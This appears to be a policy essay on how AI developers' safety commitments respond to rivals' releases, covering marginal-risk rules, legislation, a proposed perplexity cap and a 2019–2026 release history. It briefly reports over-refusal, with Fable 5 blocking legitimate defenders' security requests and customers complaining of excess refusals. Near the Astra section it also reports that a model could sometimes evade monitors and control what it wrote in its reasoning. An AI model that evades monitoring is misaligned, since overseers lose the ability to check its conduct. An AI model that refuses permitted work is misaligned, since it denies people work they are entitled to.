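Most rival clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that one release adds to what others already offer. The best defence of this approach is that withholding something people can easily get elsewhere protects no one. If people can already learn from a freely downloadable model how to exploit a software flaw, a second company that refuses to explain it mainly inconveniences the engineers trying to repair it. Refusing could also do harm by sending users to a supplier with weaker safeguards.

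This defence is sound when the second release adds nothing, but the second model may be cheaper, easier to use or more reliable than the first. It also adds a second source of the capability, which matters if the first developer later repairs its safeguards or a court orders it to withdraw its model.

A more basic problem arises when several companies reason this way. Suppose two companies offer the same dangerous help, and either one alone would lead to ten attacks a year. If one withdraws, its users switch to the other, and there are still ten attacks. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, although there would be no attacks if both withdrew.

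### How small additions build up

Marginal-risk rules can also ratchet upwards, as in the "boiling frog" scenario of the *International AI Safety Report*. Suppose that each release may add 5 per cent to the risk already present. If the risk was *R*₀ at the start, then after *n* releases it is

*Rₙ* = *R*₀ × 1.05ⁿ

If each release raises the risk by 5 per cent, ten releases raise it by about 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). If five developers each released three models a year, the risk would double within the year. No developer would have broken the rule, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

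One remedy is to fix the baseline. If the rule capped risk at 20 per cent above its level in a chosen year, it would allow the first three releases, which would raise risk by about 16 per cent in total, but forbid the fourth, which would bring the increase to about 22 per cent.

OpenAI already uses a fixed baseline to classify biological and chemical capabilities. It rates a model High if the model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so models released since then do not make a new one look less dangerous. But OpenAI can still loosen the safeguards it requires for a High model when a rival loosens its own.

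Fixed baselines have drawbacks too. The fourth developer in the example has to hold back its model while the first three go on selling theirs, even if it is just as careful. A limited allowance also gives companies another reason to hurry, because it rewards whoever uses it first.

An absolute ceiling on total risk would avoid this only if it also applied to models already on the market, so that earlier developers had to strengthen their safeguards to make room for later ones. No company can require that of its rivals, but a regulator could, except for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. The ceiling would also require measuring total risk, which current tests cannot do reliably.

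### Legal limits that do not depend on rivals

A law can stop a cascade by setting a minimum that applies whatever competitors do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to this. Signing it is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers must identify the serious risks a model poses, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable before going ahead. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template framework with the same steps, based mainly on the code.

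The code gives lighter treatment to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. Although this resembles marginal-risk reasoning, the existing model must itself count as a safe reference, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. A rival's reckless release would normally fail both requirements, whereas under a rival clause a developer can benefit from being slightly better than an unsafe model.

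American state laws rely more on the companies' own promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change. The law therefore discourages companies from loosening their frameworks secretly much more than from doing so openly, and a company that uses a published rival clause as written is following its framework.

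California's law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer.

In early December 2026, Congress had three stronger proposals before it, none of them law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

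Liability raises *P*, the penalty a follower expects, even for a company that cares nothing about victims. But if a rival's model would have caused the same harm, the company might argue in court that its own model added no marginal risk. Requiring approval avoids this problem if officials apply a fixed standard. If they compare each model with those already on sale, the ratchet remains, but it operates through the government's decisions instead of the company's.

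### A shared limit for every laboratory

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits that no laboratory would cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for a series of such limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a laboratory which holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Anthropic had given much the same reason for dropping its promise in February, but OpenAI used it to argue for a common promise.

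The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, and its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token)

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. Lower scores are better. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the case for this measure is that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. He expects further major capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

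Comparing laboratories is harder than the formula suggests. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 300. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 2.5 and 2.0, so the second appears much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion.

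Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but raised three objections. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes the reply in detail.

The first is that perplexity measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, scoring 137 against 149. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

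Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He adds that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. He would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

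Independent analysts reached similar conclusions. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If leading closed models behaved the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a cap would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing development. They add that companies could game it, though less easily than a rule that lets each company write its own argument that a model is safe.

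Even an imperfect common limit might be easier to keep than separate promises, because rivals could see who had crossed it. But OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the limit or the test for whether a company has crossed it, and a limit also needs a rule for what happens after the first violation. If every company kept an exception for reckless rivals, one developer that refused to join could release all the others from their promises. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, had already called for governments to change the incentives and help with monitoring. Without such help, the shared limit would depend on each laboratory's willingness to keep to it after another had broken it.

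## What developers did after a rival released first

AI developers have been reacting to one another's releases since at least 2019, with no shared limit. Much of the record comes from the companies themselves, and their public reasons may not be the ones that mattered most. But the record also includes dates, terms of access and safeguards, which outsiders can compare.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in fluent prose. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI at first published only a version with less than a tenth as many. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and looked for signs of misuse between releases.

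In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had copied GPT-2 and would publish his version, but then changed his mind. Although he did not think the model was dangerous, he thought developers needed to get used to being cautious before somebody built one that was. The next year he helped found EleutherAI, which later published several larger models, so even he did not treat GPT-2's size as a lasting limit on what to publish.

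Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own version of the full GPT-2 model in August, six months after OpenAI's announcement. They argued that others could easily repeat their work, an early use of the marginal-risk argument. They also argued that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. When OpenAI published the original model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so this case is a poor guide to what would happen if a company held back a model that could do serious damage.

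Google's reaction to ChatGPT is better evidence of a precedent's effect. Google had announced a similar chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had mostly kept it from the public, partly because false answers could damage its reputation as a search company. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In January 2023, The New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing AI and planned a "green lane" for faster reviews. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release.

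Google already had the technology but had decided not to release it widely, like a country that had considered depleted uranium and chosen tungsten. Unlike that country, Google changed its policy after a rival's success, because ChatGPT had raised *L*, the loss from lagging behind. However, the risks Google accepted were mostly of false or offensive answers, and a company that becomes less strict about those may still be strict about weapons.

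### Safeguards against biological misuse

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. They included filters that checked conversations for dangerous biological requests, and tighter security to stop anyone stealing the model's weights. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require these safeguards, though it had not established that it was. In one small trial, people planning a simulated biological weapons project with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

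OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent eight weeks later and rated it "High" for biology, which required similar safeguards. OpenAI also called the rating a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. On 1 August Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reported that the model had reached an early-warning level for the same kind of risk, and added protections.

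OpenAI would probably have rated some model High in the summer of 2025 whatever Anthropic had done, though Anthropic's caution could still have raised the standard for others. In February, three months before Opus 4, OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its April framework had already set out the safeguards that a High model would need.

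Some developers were less careful. On 9 July, xAI released Grok 4, which performed about as well as the leading models on many tests. It did so without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for this. In August, xAI published a report that described a filter for requests about biological and chemical weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 six days after Anthropic released Opus 4, though R1 was probably less capable than Opus 4.

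### OpenAI's open-weight release

DeepSeek had published the first version of R1 in January 2025, and it came close to matching OpenAI's best public model at the time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was unusually frank about DeepSeek's influence. He responded that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases, and a few days later said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models and needed a different strategy. On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

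Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how much harm someone could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and offensive cyber operations, as a well-resourced attacker might, and then compared it with other models.

The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other developers' open-weight models and did not substantially advance what was already available. The researchers wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release the unaltered model.

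Comparing gpt-oss with o3 holds it to a fixed standard, while comparing it with other open models tests its marginal risk. One of those models, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only 25 days old when OpenAI released gpt-oss. The fixed standard alone may have been enough to justify the release. A model that reached High but added little to what other open models offered would be a harder case, and the paper does not say whether OpenAI would have released it.

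OpenAI tested gpt-oss more strictly than most publishers of open weights had tested their models, and other developers could adopt the method. But gpt-oss also became part of the baseline for the next release.

### Mythos Preview and the first rivals

By 2026 the most urgent decisions were about offensive cyber capability. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

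Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it to look for flaws in important systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Its main reason was that such capabilities would soon spread to developers less committed to safety, so defenders needed a head start.

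Seven days later OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that would refuse fewer requests from security professionals. The company planned to admit thousands of people and hundreds of teams to its access programme once they had verified their identities, and to reserve the new model for the highest tiers. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called this "a direct response" to Anthropic.

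The evidence that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic is mixed. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) does not mention Anthropic, and dates the access programme to February, two months before Mythos Preview. OpenAI's stated reason was that it expected to release more capable models within months. But according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), an OpenAI researcher told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, which sounds like a criticism of Anthropic's hand-picked list. OpenAI had probably planned the programme anyway, but may have chosen the date, or at least the sales pitch, with Anthropic in mind.

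GPT-5.4-Cyber was less powerful than Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5, a general model, was a closer match. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) dates the release of GPT-5.5 to about two weeks before 7 May, so it came a little over two weeks after Mythos Preview. In May, OpenAI released a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to a limited group.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared the two developers' models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In further results from the institute, GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10, and a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. If GPT-5.5 and the later Mythos version were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more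 than a third of the time. The later Mythos version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

The two companies drew opposite conclusions about models of similar ability. In April, OpenAI said it expected its existing kind of safeguards to be enough for its next, more powerful models. In June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. By then GPT-5.5 had been on sale for more than a month.

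### How access widened during 2026

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to its original 50 or so partners. It said the early partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. It predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the same technology, to the general public. The model passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Vetted users could get the same model with fewer restrictions under the name Mythos 5. In Fable 5, Anthropic blocked both defenders' and attackers' requests, so it didn't have to tell them apart. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for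 general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted this would also affect some legitimate work.

After the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then suspended access for everyone. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that the government lifted the order after a couple of weeks and that access returned from 1 July. No company's framework provides for anything this abrupt, and the order did not depend on what any competitor had released.

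OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer when it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the break-in had started a broader change in how laboratories thought about safety. If so, that accident did more to slow OpenAI down than any rival's example.

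Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public, but that same month it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip".

On 3 September, two days after confirming the Critical rating, OpenAI released Astra broadly under the name GPT-6 Astra. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

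This is a large improvement, but about one attempt in twelve still succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who made eight of them would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). OpenAI also relies on other protections, such as monitoring and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. Monitoring had become less dependable, however. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to.

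In October Anthropic replaced its partner list with three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for. This was closer to the system OpenAI had announced in April. OpenAI had meanwhile moved towards Anthropic's approach by reserving Astra's most dangerous functions for a few testers. After six months, both companies were selling a restricted model to everyone and a less restricted one to people they had vetted.

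### The December tests

In December the Institute published results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network. The Institute and the security company SpecterOps had built it over five months without deliberately leaving a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November with another Critical rating, broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

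| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Institute agreed that the results supported the Critical rating for both models.

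The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Testers had also switched off the safeguards, so the results measure what someone who got past them could do, not what an ordinary customer can do. The AI Security Institute said in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expected to test other developers' models later. Until it does, nobody can tell from these tests whether OpenAI had a lead or how long it lasted.

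### Models that companies held back

Some of the most capable models have not been released to the public. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release "Model 2", which it described as noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic called this a normal part of research, since it trains many models it never intends to sell.

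By November more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI had said that both companies had far more powerful models than any they had released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model while it improved security.

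If the report is accurate, two close rivals were each holding back something valuable, which one would not expect if every developer were racing to release as soon as it could. But the restraint has limits. The sources were anonymous, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. A company that cannot yet control a model also has commercial reasons not to sell it, so holding it back doesn't necessarily reflect a norm. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, its second Critical model, earlier that month.

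Both companies also kept using unreleased models internally. Anthropic used Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A capability can be used without being released, and the Hugging Face break-in came from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could buy. As Anthropic told Mills, keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal use is also hard for competitors to observe, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

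### Distillation and the lag of open models

A capability can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, without any well-known rival deciding the risk is worth taking. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University used 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model to train a smaller model, Alpaca, for less than $600. Later studies found that such cheap imitations copied a model's style better than its knowledge, but the method works better with more and better examples. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

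A developer that distils a model does not automatically copy its safeguards, because any filters that run alongside the model stay on the original company's computers. The terms of release therefore affect how far a capability spreads. Outsiders could not easily collect the outputs of Mythos Preview, because only about 50 organisations had access. Blocking cyber questions in a public model gives imitators fewer examples of attacks to learn from. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute considers cyber skill increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, imitators could learn some of it from ordinary programming work that no filter would block.

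Open-weight developers also catch up through their own research. In 2025 evaluations, the AI Security Institute put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in cyber capability, and it later found a narrower gap. If the 6-to-10-month gap still applied, open models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. The Institute warns against such extrapolation because its measurements predate the sudden improvement that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

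In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both warned American policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that they have a commercial interest, since tighter scrutiny of open models would help companies that sell closed ones. The warning could still be right, because a safeguard on a closed model loses much of its value once anyone can download an equally capable model without it.

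### Comparing the sequences

The table compares each follower's safeguards with those of the developer that went first. The gap is the time from the first announcement or release to the follower's.

| First mover | Follower | Gap | Follower's safeguards | Follower's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 announced but withheld, February 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen, full-size copy | 6 months | Weaker | Others could easily copy it; useful for detecting fake text |
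| OpenAI, ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google, Bard | 16 weeks | Roughly equal, but looser than Google's earlier practice | Reported willingness to accept more risk |
| DeepSeek, R1 weights, January 2025 | OpenAI, gpt-oss | 6½ months | Stronger testing before release | Change of view on open models; little added risk |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | xAI, Grok 4 | 7 weeks | Apparently weaker at launch | None published at launch |
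| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | 8 weeks | Roughly equal | Precaution |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 weeks | Roughly equal | Early warning in its own tests |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4-Cyber (less capable) | 1 week | Wider access, with identity checks | Defenders of all sizes need the tools |
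| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Just over 2 weeks | Weaker limits on access | Existing safeguards expected to be sufficient |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No comparable published test of a rival | Unknown | Unknown | – |

Developers that released after a rival did not consistently weaken their safeguards. The safeguards that were weakest compared with the first mover's came mostly from developers that had never accepted the first mover's standard, such as xAI and the two graduates who copied GPT-2. Google is the clearest case of a company lowering its own standard. The labels are rough because safeguards differ in kind and no common measure exists to compare them. For example, a public model that refuses most dangerous requests and a permissive model available to 50 organisations could carry similar risks.

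### Can a cautious first mover raise the standard?

A first release sets an example of how to release a capability, as well as what to release. When Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed biology safeguards in 2025, later developers could copy them, and critics could use them as a standard for judging those developers. Researchers could criticize xAI for publishing no safety report because other companies had made such reports normal. A careful first release can therefore raise the expected penalty *P* that a follower must weigh before releasing carelessly.

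The cyber record partly supports this. Anthropic chose a restricted release for Mythos Preview, though it could have released it to the public and let rivals decide whether to match it. OpenAI later used restricted releases for GPT-5.5-Cyber and for Astra's most advanced functions. But OpenAI had started its access programme before Mythos Preview, so it may have got the idea mainly from its own earlier work.

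Customers who dislike a company's safeguards can also switch to a more permissive rival, which puts pressure on the cautious company even if that rival has set no new precedent. In September Anthropic updated its models partly in response to complaints that they were too quick to refuse requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A high standard seems most likely to spread among a few companies that fear the same lawsuits and regulators, and whose staff read each other's reports. It spreads much less easily to open-weight developers, who may even benefit from the first mover's caution because it leaves them customers nobody else is serving.

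### Telling followers from parallel developers

Short gaps between releases are weak evidence that one caused the other. Suppose four rivals each release a major model every 60 days on average, at random times and without paying attention to anyone else. The chance that at least one of them releases something within *t* days of a given date is

1 − exp(−4*t*/60)

This is 37 per cent for a gap of one week and 98 per cent for eight weeks. These numbers are invented, but frontier developers release models often enough that gaps like those in the table could arise by coincidence.

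GPT-5.5 was probably close to finished when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, since training and testing a leading model takes longer than two weeks. The announcement could still have influenced when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, who got access, and how strict the safeguards were.

The best evidence on those points would be a company's plans from the day before its rival's release. Google's case is fairly convincing because its product already existed and its attitude to risk reportedly changed after the release. OpenAI's biology rating looks more like parallel development, given the company's warning in February. The public record contains no earlier plan for GPT-5.5 to compare with the final one.

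Developers could settle more of these cases by giving an outside auditor a dated release plan before each launch, stating the intended date, users and safeguards. If a rival then released first, the auditor could check what the company changed. An unchanged plan would point to parallel development. If the company moved the release earlier or dropped a test, the rival's release would be a likely cause, especially if internal messages cited it. The plans could stay secret until after the launch, so they would reveal little to competitors. But each company already expects the others to release soon, and the auditor would miss any effect this pressure had on the original plan.
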